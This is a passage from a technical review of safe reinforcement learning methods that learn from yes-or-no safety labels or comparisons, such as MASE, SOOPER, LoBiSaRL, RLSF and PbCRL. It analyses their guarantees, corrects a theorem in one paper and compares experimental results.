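The penalty grows as uncertainty shrinks. With c = 1, it is −2 when Γ is 0.5 and −100 when Γ is 0.01. Early in training, many stops are false alarms, because a safe action exists but the agent can't identify it yet. A large penalty then would teach the agent to avoid routes that may be good. Later, a stop is more likely to mean that the agent has reached a state with no safe action.

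Wachi and colleagues prove that the best policy under these penalties eventually becomes the best safe policy in the original task. They assume that the best safe policy always stays at least ζ below the limit and that every margin of error has shrunk to ζ/2 or less. If c is large enough, the penalty for a single stop then exceeds the reward the agent can collect in a whole episode, so the best policy under the penalties never triggers a stop.

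In tests on 100 random 20-by-20 grid worlds, MASE and SNO-MDP collected the same reward and had no violations when the safety limit was fixed. When the limit changed over time, SNO-MDP had 87 episodes with a violation, while MASE had none and collected 2.4 times as much reward. SNO-MDP was not designed for a changing limit, so this result mainly shows that MASE can handle a wider range of tasks.

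In the two Safety Gym tasks described earlier, where MASE always stayed within its limit, it relied heavily on the stop:

| Task | Stops in all 500 episodes | Stops in the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 154 | 24 |
| CarGoal1 | 397 | 46 |

Its final policies also collected less reward than those of CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, which exceeded the limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to overcautious margins of error, which stop episodes early and cut exploration short. But stopping early did prevent violations. A similar method that ends an episode only after a violation learned at about the same rate but exceeded the limit in most episodes.

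A stop in a simulator only cuts the episode short, but in a house the owner has to find the robot and carry it back to its dock. At five minutes per stop, 397 stops would take 33 hours, and nearly half of the runs would still need a stop at the end of training. The penalty c in MASE doesn't account for this time, because the proof only requires c to be large compared with the rewards. A larger c might reduce later stops, but it can't prevent those caused by the agent having too little data. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive, especially in remote or hazardous places, and suggest that the agent could learn to return on its own.

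The stop must also work in states where there may be no safe ordinary action. Wendl and colleagues object that it can effectively "stop time" at any state. Only a simulator could do that for the car in front of the wall. An action that is safe in every state is a known safe policy, so MASE still needs the assumption and relies on a person or a simulator to make it true.

MASE ran on yes-or-no labels in Safety Gym, but only with a limit that allowed some unsafe actions. If the robot may take none, it can't start without prior data. The margins of error are so wide at first that the highest plausible cost of every action is 1, and an emergency stop only returns the robot to where it already is. The proofs also assume that cost follows a smooth model, so a label would again have to be a noisy reading of a probability.

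### A cautious policy to fall back on

SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, falls back on a prior policy that may be bad at the task. Designers can train this policy in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data. The policy must keep the expected total cost within the budget from the start of an episode, even under the worst dynamics consistent with the initial knowledge. From any other state, its expected cost must be no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget.

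The prior policy therefore doesn't have to be safe everywhere. One metre from the wall, it is allowed to crash the car, because every other policy would crash it too. SOOPER has to hand control to the prior policy long before the car gets that close. LoBiSaRL also starts with a policy that need not be safe everywhere, but its policy has to change the state slowly.

Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If this forecast plus the cost so far is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action. The forecast uses the average of the plausible models and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

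Suppose the robot's budget is 0.1 unsafe actions per run, and its prior policy cleans only the living room. At the living-room door, the forecast for rolling into the hallway and then going back is 0.06, so the robot enters. Two metres from the stairs, the forecast for rolling further is 0.12, so the prior policy takes over and turns the robot round.

SOOPER improves its own policy in episodes simulated with the dynamics it has learned so far. A simulated episode ends where the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would collect from there. The agent learns to avoid these takeovers when it can collect more reward by continuing. A bonus for unfamiliar actions leads it to collect data that make its forecasts less uncertain, so the prior policy takes over less often.

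Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every episode. Over N episodes, regret grows no faster than I^3.5 √N, where I measures how much information the data can give about the dynamics. This bound guarantees that average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if I grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER with different prior policies. On one navigation task, it reached similar final results from three prior policies with different levels of caution. On the race car, SOOPER started from a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving and improved on it without exceeding the budget.

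A good prior policy can also speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target in a navigation task and compared SOOPER with a method that braked the robot when it was in danger. Both methods started from the same learned policy. Braking kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with SOOPER. The two methods also used different rules for when to intervene, so the choice of fallback may not explain the whole difference.

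Unlike MASE, SOOPER doesn't need a person to respond to each intervention. Most of the work comes earlier, when somebody has to produce a prior policy that stays within budget. If the simulator is wrong in a way its designers did not allow for, the guarantee fails.

SOOPER learns from a numeric cost at each step, but in some experiments the cost was close to a yes-or-no label. In the navigation tasks, it was the sum of three yes-or-no checks for collisions, objects knocked too fast and entry into a hazardous area. The race car's cost was more informative because it depended on the energy of an impact. Labels can therefore work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover a cost that jumps from 0 to 1.

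### A safe zone that grows with the model

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* presents SEE, an algorithm that computes its own fallback. It starts with a rough model that lists every state each action might lead to, instead of a policy already known to be safe. The true dynamics must be deterministic, and the true next state must always be on the list.

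A *feasible zone* is a closed set of state-action pairs, like ASE's safe set, so the agent can stay inside it forever. Every state in it satisfies the safety constraint. The car one metre from the wall is outside every feasible zone, and so is any action that might put the car in that position.

SEE repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. The agent tries every action in the zone. SEE records where each one leads and uses the results to rule out possible outcomes of actions outside the zone.

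For the first step, SEE gives each pair an urgency score G, which it finds by repeatedly applying

G(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · max over s′ of min over a′ of G(s′, a′)

Here c(s) is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, s′ ranges over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the agent could be forced into a violation in N steps however well it acts, G is γᴺ. If it can always avoid a violation, G is 0 and the pair belongs to the zone.

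The second step requires a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes by one unit. Suppose a hallway consists of numbered squares, with the stairs at square 10. The robot can stand still or go "forward", which always moves it one square, but it knows only that "forward" moves it one, two or three. At first, "forward" is in the zone only up to square 6, because from square 7 the robot might land on the stairs.

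The robot then finds that "forward" from square 6 leads to square 7. With L = 2, "forward" from square 7 can lead at most two squares beyond square 7, to square 9, so it joins the zone. The robot can't use the same reasoning to rule out reaching the stairs from square 8, so the zone stops growing. With L = 1.5, "forward" from square 8 would join too, and the robot would have found every safe move. With L = 3, the zone would never grow.

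Safe exploration reaches what the paper calls an *equilibrium* when neither the zone nor the model can improve any further. The paper proves that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after a finite number of rounds. Ruling out every impossible outcome is computationally very hard, so in practice SEE uses a faster test that misses some. This can make the zone smaller than necessary, but not less safe.

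In simulations of three control tasks, SEE had no violations. The table shows how much of the largest possible zone it found with the default settings:

| Task | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Moving object with adjustable acceleration | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

These results depended strongly on prior knowledge. In the first task, raising L from 1.9 to 2.0 reduced the share from 100% to about 1%. SEE was also given the exact dynamics in a small region at the start of the first two tasks. Without this information, it found only 0.04% of the zone in the first task. All three tasks used coarse grids, and the computing time of the second step grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

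SEE needs precise measurements of where each action leads, but its safety constraint needs only a yes-or-no label for each state, because the formula for G uses only c(s). SEE must have these labels before the agent visits the states. An owner could label the 1,271 states in the first task by hand, but a robot that sees the house through a camera would need a rule for labelling images it has never received.

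## Does LoBiSaRL, which set out to drop all four assumptions, succeed?

LoBiSaRL partly succeeds. It learns from labels, and it doesn't need known dynamics or a policy that is safe in every state. But its guarantee holds only where a cautious policy is already safe in every state within reach, and it relies on a number that is hard to get from labels. Its main theorem also contains a mistake that is easy to correct.

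LoBiSaRL is designed to meet the long-term requirement, which covers every action until the end of the episode. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists only four methods for a joint requirement of this kind, and one assumes that the dynamics are linear and known to the designer.

### Four formal assumptions

Wachi and colleagues replace the four assumptions they criticise with four of their own:

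1. **Safety follows a GLM.** The curve μ is usually the logistic one, and the agent knows the m features but not the weights. The feature vector has length at most 1, and the weight vector has length at most √m.
2. **The curve is smooth and never completely flat.** Near the true weights, its slope is at least some ξ above zero.
3. **The features are smooth.** If the state and the action change by a total distance D, the features change by at most L_φ × D.
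4. **A conservative policy exists, and the agent knows it.** This policy picks similar actions in similar states, and it moves the agent at most a distance d̄ per step. Any other action moves the agent at most d̄ + ηx, where x is the distance between that action and the conservative one.

For a self-driving car, the LoBiSaRL paper suggests a conservative policy that drives at a low constant speed. The fourth assumption does not imply that this policy is safe.

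LoBiSaRL allows the dynamics to be random and unknown, but the designer must know a firm limit on how far the agent can move in one step. This rules out normally distributed errors in its movement.

### How far can safety fall?

The agent can't predict where it will be in 20 steps, but it can work out the worst case. As before, the score of an action is ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩. Let x_t be the distance between the agent's action at step t and the conservative one. From one step to the next, two things can change the score:

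- The agent moves by at most d̄ + ηx_t.
- Its action changes by at most x_t + L♯ × (distance moved) + x_{t+1}, where L♯ limits how much the conservative action differs between states.

Multiplying the sum by L_φ limits the change in the features, and multiplying again by √m limits the change in the score. Adding up all the steps from t to the end of the episode gives

largest fall = L₁ { L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t + L₃(x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T }

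where L₁ = √m L_φ, L₂ = (1 + L♯)d̄ and L₃ = 2 + η(1 + L♯).

The first term is present even if the agent always follows the conservative policy. The others come from departing from it. A departure in the middle of the episode adds L₃ times its size, because it changes the agent's action twice, when the agent leaves the conservative policy and when it returns, and also moves the agent further.

These invented numbers show how the margin grows. Suppose the vacuuming robot has 100 features, so its highest possible score is 10. Its action is the distance it aims to roll in one step. The conservative policy always chooses 4 centimetres, and a slip adds at most 1 centimetre, so d̄ is 5 centimetres, η is 1 and L♯ is 0. If the features change by at most 0.1 per metre, then L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.05 and L₃ = 3, with distances in metres.

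Suppose also that the score must never drop below z = 6.88, which means that each action is safe with a probability of about 99.9%. The table shows the score the robot needs now to be sure of staying at or above 6.88 until the end of the run.

| Steps left | Conservative policy | 2 cm further at every step | 10 cm further at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.13 | 7.43 | 8.63 |
| 10 | 7.38 | 7.98 | 10.38 |
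| 25 | 8.13 | 9.63 | 15.63 |
| 49 | 9.33 | 12.27 | 24.03 |

No action can score more than 10, so at the start of a 50-step run the robot may creep along but can't plan to go even 2 centimetres further at every step.

### How LoBiSaRL picks an action

The true score is unknown, so the agent uses the larger of two lower bounds. The first is the GLM's estimate from the labels minus a margin of error, as in SPO-LF, and it improves as the agent collects data. The second comes from smoothness. It is the score of the conservative action in the initial state, f♯(s₁), minus the most the score can have fallen since. This bound needs no labels from the current run, so it is more useful early in training.

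At each step, LoBiSaRL then does the following:

1. It looks for a policy with a high expected reward, minus λ times a weighted sum of the distances x from the conservative policy.
2. It works out the set of safe actions, which contains every action a that satisfies ℓ(s_t, a) − L₁{L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t} ≥ z. Here ℓ is the better of the two lower bounds.
3. If the policy's action is in this set, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action in the set that is closest to it.

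After each episode, the algorithm adjusts λ according to the smallest gap between ℓ and z, letting the agent deviate more from the conservative policy when the gap is wide and less when it is narrow.

The condition in the second step does not account for future departures from the conservative policy. An action is therefore acceptable if the agent could follow that policy from the next step on and keep its score above z.

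Suppose the conservative action at the robot's dock has a score of 9.5, and the robot has crept along for the first 19 steps. At step 20, the smoothness bound on the conservative action's score is 8.5. Subtracting the reserve of 1.5 for the remaining 30 steps leaves 7.0, which is 0.12 more than necessary, so the robot can roll up to 4 centimetres further than usual. If the GLM later gives a lower bound of 8.9 for the robot's intended action, the robot can roll up to 26 centimetres further.

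LoBiSaRL can be seen as an instantaneous rule with a higher threshold. The threshold falls as the episode nears its end, and it is higher for actions that differ more from the conservative one.

### A mistake in the theorem

The main theorem says that if the condition holds at step t, then every action from t to T is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − μ(z))^(T−t)

provided that the agent's lower bound is correct. The proof reaches this formula by saying that each action is safe with a probability of at least 1 − μ(z). But the model gives the probability of safety as μ(score), and the score is at least z, so each action is safe with a probability of at least μ(z). The paper itself uses μ(z) in this way when it states the rule for a single action. There are also T − t + 1 actions from step t to step T, counting both. The corrected bound is

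μ(z)^(T−t+1)

The same mistake appears on the poster that Wachi and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, and in their slides.

The mistake doesn't affect the rest of the proof or the steps of the algorithm, but it matters to anyone who uses the printed formula to choose z. For a 95% guarantee over 50 steps, the formula gives z = −6.86. The agent could then take actions that are unsafe 99.9% of the time. The corrected formula gives z = 6.88, the value in the robot example.

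### What the corrected theorem can promise

The first assumption limits how safe any action can be, because a feature vector of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most √m can't produce a score above √m. Wachi and colleagues say this scaling loses no generality, but it limits how strong the guarantee can be. The figures below are not in the paper. They follow from its scaling and the corrected bound if every action in the run has the highest possible score.

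| Features | Highest probability that an action is safe | Best guarantee for 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 95.9% | 13% |
| 25 | 99.3% | 71% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 99.8% |

A 95% guarantee over 50 steps therefore requires at least 48 features, and more if the agent allows for uncertainty or for a fall in its score.

Allowing longer weights, with some limit S in place of √m, would raise the ceiling but also increase the largest possible fall in proportion to S. Over 49 conservative steps, the score can drop from S to S(1 − 49 L_φ L₂), which is above zero only if L_φ L₂ is less than 1/49. So however long the weights are, the limit on how much one conservative step can change the features must be less than about 2% of their maximum length.

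This is hard to reconcile with hazards like stairs and cords. In the robot example, the score can change by at most 1 per metre, so the robot would have to travel nearly 7 metres from a place where an action is 99.9% safe to reach one where it is 50% safe. At the top of a real staircase, the same drop happens within centimetres. A longer weight vector allows a sharper change, but then the robot has to reserve more for every step it has left.

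### Where the conservative policy must be safe

In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) write that SABRE and LoBiSaRL both rely on a known safe policy. This is plainly true of SABRE, but it seems wrong at first for LoBiSaRL, because its formal assumptions don't require the conservative policy to be safe anywhere.

However, the safety condition reintroduces much of the requirement. Suppose the condition holds with T − t steps left. Within a distance of (T − t)d̄ from the agent's current state, the conservative action's score can differ from its current value by at most L₁L₂(T − t). The condition includes a margin of exactly this size, so the conservative action must score at least z in all of those states. Therefore, **LoBiSaRL's condition can hold only if the conservative policy is safe enough everywhere within that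 distance.** The paper doesn't state this conclusion, but it follows from the paper's assumptions.

The robot's conservative policy can move it up to 2.45 metres in 49 steps. At the start of a run, creeping forward must therefore be safe everywhere within 2.45 metres of the dock, including at the top of any stairs there. If the conservative policy were standing still, d̄ would only have to account for small slips, and the distance would shrink. But standing still is the same known safe policy that SABRE uses.

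The paper's own example, a car travelling at 100 km/h, has a more serious problem. The limit d̄ must hold in every state, including those in which the car is already going that fast. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, such a car moves 2.8 metres per step whatever the driver does, so d̄ is at least 2.8 metres. With 49 steps left, the conservative policy must then be safe in every state within 136 metres. If there is a wall 100 metres ahead, one of those states is a car at full speed just in front of it, so the condition fails. A driver would need only about 50 metres to stop, but the bound uses distance without regard to direction, so it does not account for braking.

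This is still progress over SABRE's assumption, because LoBiSaRL can handle states that have no safe action, such as the one just in front of the wall, as long as they are far enough away.

### The experiment

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random 20-by-20 grid worlds. The agent started in a corner, far from the squares with the highest rewards, and each episode lasted 50 steps. It could move up, down, left or right, and it moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. Each agent received 10 initial samples to fit the GLM.

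The experiments compared LoBiSaRL with four other agents. One moved at random, and one pursued reward and ignored safety. A third used a linear model of safety, based on the method of Amani and colleagues. The fourth applied only the instantaneous requirement, as SPO-LF does. Rewards are given relative to those of the agent that ignored safety.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 23.2 ± 10.3 |
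| Ignores safety | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 26.8 ± 13.6 |
| Linear model | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 18.3 ± 5.7 |
| Instantaneous requirement | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 3.3 ± 2.2 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and collected about 12% less reward than the instantaneous agent. If each grid world counts as one trial, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the algorithm would take an unsafe action in fewer than about 3% of similar worlds. In their slides, Wachi and colleagues describe it as "often too conservative".

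The comparison with the instantaneous agent is the most informative, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from looking ahead, because LoBiSaRL also requires a higher score. An instantaneous agent with a stricter fixed threshold might have avoided most of the 3.3 unsafe actions too. The experiment left out both this agent and SABRE, the closest competing method for labels and unknown random dynamics. The result for the linear model is weak evidence about the method of Amani and colleagues, because that method is designed for numeric readings and a known safe action.

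The description of the experiment also leaves out which conservative policy the agent used, how many features there were and how Wachi and colleagues counted unsafe actions, all of which a reader would need to interpret the zero. With 10 features and the paper's scaling, even the safest action would get the label "unsafe" about 4% of the time, or twice in a 50-step episode. If they counted labels, an average of 0.0 would then be practically impossible. They may have used more features or counted visits to a fixed unsafe region, like the one in the paper's example map.

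A bigger problem with that map is that LoBiSaRL's condition cannot hold at the start. The agent has no action for staying put, so away from the walls even the conservative policy moves it a full square, and d̄ is at least one square. The furthest corner is 38 moves from the start, fewer than the 49 steps left after the first. By the argument above, the condition would require the conservative action to be safe enough in every square of the grid, but the map has a region the agent must not enter.

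If distance means the number of squares, the experiment can't have enforced the theorem's condition with valid constants. Its good result is evidence that LoBiSaRL's approach can work when tuned well, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The algorithm itself has three further gaps. First, LoBiSaRL omits the eigenvalue condition that Li and colleagues attach to the GLM's error bound. This condition would require about 8 billion billion labels for 48 features and weights of the maximum length. With only 10 samples and more than 10 features, the agent couldn't compute the bound, because the matrix W would have no inverse.

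This gap is fairly easy to close in theory. LoBiSaRL could compute the first of its two lower bounds from the 2024 confidence set by Lee and colleagues, which needs no such condition.

The second gap is harder to close. The smoothness bound starts from f♯(s₁), the true score of the conservative action in the initial state. This score depends on the unknown weights, but the paper treats it as given without listing it among the assumptions. An algorithm for yes-or-no feedback therefore needs one numeric safety value before it starts.

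The robot could try to estimate that value from labels. In the example, it needs a score of at least 9.33 at its dock, which corresponds to about one failure in 11,000 tries. By the rule of three, it would have no guarantee until it had started about 34,000 runs with the conservative action and received the label "safe" every time.

The third gap is that LoBiSaRL has no rule for what to do when the set of safe actions is empty. The algorithm always picks the closest action in the set, and the theorem assumes the set contains one. The set can become empty during an episode if the agent moves to a state with unfamiliar features, where the GLM's margin of error is wider.

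The paper's bounds suggest that if the set of safe actions becomes empty partway through an episode, the agent can follow the conservative policy for the rest of it. When the agent last found a safe action, it checked that it could do this without its score dropping below z, and that guarantee still holds. If the set is empty at the first step, there is no earlier guarantee, so the robot would have to stay switched off or somebody would have to give it more data.

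### Which assumptions are gone?

| Assumption | Does LoBiSaRL drop it? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric safety feedback | Mostly | A GLM with known, smooth features; one numeric score for the initial state |
| No guarantee of safety during learning | Yes, once the theorem is corrected and the error bound replaced | A start at which the safety condition already holds |
| Known, deterministic dynamics | Yes | A known limit on how far each action can move the agent |
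| A known safe policy | Partly | A conservative policy that is safe in every state within a certain distance |

LoBiSaRL makes its clearest gain on dynamics. The agent can stay safe without learning where its actions lead or knowing the probabilities of different outcomes. The drawback is that it has to treat every direction as equally dangerous.

The designer also has to know the constants L_φ, L♯, d̄ and η. If any is set too small, the guarantee fails without warning, and if they are set too large, the agent can't move. The designer could measure d̄ and η by driving the robot around an empty room. L_φ is a property of the features, so it can also be known in principle. But when the features come from camera images, a small movement can change them abruptly, for example when a cord comes into view from behind a chair.

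### Later work

None of the later methods described here repairs LoBiSaRL directly. They exchange its assumptions for others.

Pflueger and Everett object that LoBiSaRL and SABRE need a known safe policy and someone to supply true safety labels. They also find that the assumptions about the form of the safety function make both algorithms hard to use in the real world. Their own method, SAVMPC, uses no labels. It instead assumes that harm is irreversible, so an agent can never return from an unsafe state to a safe one.

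Before each action, SAVMPC uses a simulator to predict the next state. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from there back to the current state, or close to it. If it finds one, the next state must be safe, because there is no way back from an unsafe state. If it doesn't, it tries another action, and after a fixed number of failures it ends the run.

In 300,000 random 10-step runs of a simulated robot among 15 obstacles, this check never classified an unsafe state as safe. It wrongly rejected safe actions about 264,000 times with a strict definition of "close" and about 28,000 times with a looser one.

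SAVMPC needs neither numeric feedback nor labels, but it again assumes known dynamics, because its simulator must accurately predict where each action leads. It would also miss some of the vacuuming robot's mistakes. A fall down the stairs is irreversible, but a robot that drives over a cord can usually roll back, so SAVMPC would treat the cord as safe.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the risk by learning from recorded data. Its method, PLS, trains a policy that takes target returns, the totals to aim for, as inputs. Once the policy is in use, PLS adjusts only these targets. It uses Gaussian processes to predict the actual returns and finds near-optimal targets while staying safe with high probability. Tuning a few numbers is much easier than exploring a whole house, but PLS needs the recorded data first,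 and it learns from numerical returns rather than yes-or-no feedback.

The method by Chen and colleagues, which learns from people's yes-or-no judgments, comes about as close as LoBiSaRL does to dropping all four assumptions. It doesn't need known dynamics, and with high probability every policy it tries stays within the safety limits. Its starting policy must meet those limits with some margin, but only on average over whole episodes, so the starting policy can still be unsafe in some states.

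To stay within the limits, the method adds the logarithm of each safety margin to the objective. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls steeply, which pushes the policy away from the limit. The method also keeps each update small enough that the policy can't cross the limit in one update.

Limits on expected totals are weaker than the safety LoBiSaRL aims for. The method also requires pairs of episodes that share the same random events, which it compares to estimate how a small change in the policy affects safety. A simulator can replay those events exactly, but a physical robot could hardly do so. The vacuuming robot's wheels, for example, would have to slip at the same moments in both runs.

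## What happens when one label covers a whole episode or a model's answer?

An owner who comes home to a frayed cord can tell that the robot vacuum's run was unsafe, but not which move did the damage. Labelling whole runs takes far less time than labelling every action, but the learner then has to work out which actions to avoid. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Extra safety checks during an episode narrow down when a violation happened. Low, Gong and Kumar give the example of an episode that was still safe after 20 steps and unsafe after 40, so the first violation came somewhere in steps 21 to 40. With only one label at the end, the learner has to compare many episodes to find where violations happen.

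### From runs to places

Suppose the robot makes 100 runs, and the owner labels 60 "safe" and 40 "unsafe". A cord lies in the study, and the robot damages it every time it goes in. The only way to the study is through the hallway.

| Place | Safe runs that include it | Unsafe runs that include it | Share that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Hallway | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Study | 0 | 40 | 0% |

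Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, present an algorithm called RLSF that relies on shares like these. It gives every step the label of its episode, or of a shorter segment if the evaluator labels segments. It then trains a classifier to predict these labels. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for action a in state s approaches

p(s, a) = g / (g + b)

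where g and b are how often that pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to any pair with an estimate below ½ and a cost of 0 to the rest. It would correctly avoid the study and allow the kitchen, but it would also avoid the harmless hallway.

If the labels are correct, one safe run through the hallway proves that the hallway is safe, because a run is safe only if all its steps are safe. The exact likelihood accounts for this by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. But over hundreds of steps, this product can shrink to almost zero. When Chirra and colleagues trained on such products directly, the updates either vanished or became enormous, so the team chose the cruder rule.

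The learned cost can be too high but not too low, provided that the evaluator makes no mistakes and the feedback covers every state and action. This is because an unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its share of safe labels is always zero. A single wrong "safe" label can make the learned cost too low.

Cost estimates that are too high can also persist. A robot that avoids the hallway makes no more safe runs through it, so it never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect this kind of feedback loop in their experiments. If the robot had gone on to the study every time it entered the hallway, labels on whole runs could not have separated the hallway's cost from the study's, however many labels there were.

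### How many episodes must a person watch?

RLSF alternates between collecting labels and training a policy on the learned cost with PPO-Lagrangian. To save the evaluator's time, it shows only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states, which it identifies by grouping similar states and recording which groups the evaluator has already seen. Fewer episodes qualify as the policy stabilizes. In one comparison, RLSF learned more from about 1,950 episodes selected this way than from 2,000 selected at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

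Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, using a script instead of a human evaluator. The table shows five of them. The last column compares RLSF's average reward with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs.

| Task | Steps per label | Episodes shown | Labels | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 4,170 | 94% |
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 890 | 80% |
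| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 1,063 | 65% |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 94% |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 45% |

The paper reports that RLSF came within 80% of that best run on seven of the 11 tasks, but the averages in its table give six. On the seven tasks with one label per episode, at most 1.9% of the final policy's steps were unsafe. That highest rate was on a task with a budget of zero, and it amounts to nine or ten unsafe steps in a 500-step episode.

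The Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. A script can easily produce the millions of labels this requires, but a person could not. Three driving tasks also needed a label for every step, because the untrained policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been labeled "unsafe". A reckless learner that receives only "unsafe" labels has the same problem as a careful one that receives only "safe" labels, because neither has examples of both kinds to compare.

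TraCeS, the later method by Low, Gong and Kumar, goes back to multiplying probabilities. For each step, a neural network predicts a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far estimates the probability that no violation has happened. If the factors stay near 1 until step 31, where the factor is 0.1, TraCeS attributes the violation mostly to step 31. To keep training stable, it adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and limits how low a single factor can go.

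Unlike RLSF, TraCeS doesn't require a known cost budget. The designer only chooses what share of episodes must be acceptable, which was 90% in the main tests. Low and colleagues warn that the factors may not match the true costs of each step, since different costs can explain the same labels.

### Labels and comparisons

A person can also compare two episodes and pick the better one. This choice also gives one bit, but it doesn't show whether either episode was safe. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines such comparisons with safety labels. Its method, PreSa, learns from pairs of recorded behaviour segments, using a comparison of how well the two segments did the task and a separate safety label for each.

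PreSa adjusts the policy to make preferred segments more likely, under the constraint that safe segments must be more likely than average and unsafe ones less likely. It never estimates a reward or a cost.

One of the baselines, Binary Alignment, receives only one label per segment, which is positive if the segment is both safe and preferred to the other in its pair. Another imitates every segment labelled "safe" and ignores the comparisons. A third adapts Safe RLHF, a language-model method described below, which first learns separate models of reward and cost. The table gives average normalised reward and cost on 17 simulated tasks, where a cost below 1 is within budget.

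| Method | Safety Gym: reward, cost | BulletGym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.44 |
| Binary Alignment | 0.10, 0.82 | 0.06, 1.70 | 0.00, 0.22 |
| Imitation of safe segments | 0.28, 1.20 | 0.39, 2.42 | 0.08, 0.16 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 0.24, 1.50 | 0.53, 1.71 | 0.39, 1.28 |

Binary Alignment collected almost no reward because its negative label is ambiguous. A segment may get that label for being dangerous or for being slightly slower than the segment it was paired with, and the label doesn't show which. Two yes-or-no labels, one for safety and one for performance, were much more useful than one label that combined them.

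Gong and colleagues also collected feedback from people on two simulated driving tasks. Human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF. A policy trained on general comparisons, which mixed safety with performance, reached 77%. The evaluators saw only ten episodes per method in each of three runs, so the gap between 85% and 77% could be due to chance.

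Comparisons can also be about safety, but they show only the order of the costs, not their size. If three episodes have costs of 1, 2 and 3, a perfectly consistent judge ranks them the same way as if they had costs of 1, 2 and 30. The average cost is 2 in the first case and 11 in the second, so only the first policy meets a budget of 5.

One accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs. The standard model of comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, tends to learn a more symmetric spread of costs and therefore underestimates the average. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this underestimate causes real violations.

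The PbCRL method also uses safety labels, and treats each one as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit. From these comparisons, the learner can tell where the limit is, but not how far above it an unsafe episode lies. PbCRL therefore adds a "dead zone", which pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes above some positive value instead of just above zero. During training, it adjusts this value so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in the labels.

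The table gives reward and true cost on the three navigation tasks.

| Task and budget | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5, 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 24.3, 27.0 | 5.8, 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 4.1, 41.9 | 1.1, 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | 9.0, 50.8 | −2.0, 4.3 |

RLSF was overcautious, as its one-sided errors would suggest, while the standard model went over budget on all three tasks. When three walking and running tasks are included, PbCRL met the budget on all six tasks and the standard model met it on one. However, Li and colleagues assume that people never make mistakes or contradict one another, and PbCRL also becomes overcautious if its dead zone is too wide.

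### Building a harm score for language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the conversation so far, and one label usually covers a complete answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label each answer for 14 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it was harmless in all 14. The workers also compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

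From these bits, Safe RLHF trains a cost model that assigns each answer y a number C(y). It uses the logistic curve μ in two ways:

P(y is judged more harmful than y′) = μ(C(y) − C(y′))

P(y is labelled harmful) = μ(C(y))

An answer with a cost of 2 should therefore get the label "harmful" 88% of the time, and one with a cost of −2 only 12% of the time. The labels are needed to fix the zero point, because adding 5 to every cost would change none of the predicted comparisons but make almost every answer look harmful. The comparisons help rank answers with the same label. For instance, workers may label both a rude joke and instructions for making a poison "harmful", but they will nearly always pick the instructions as worse.

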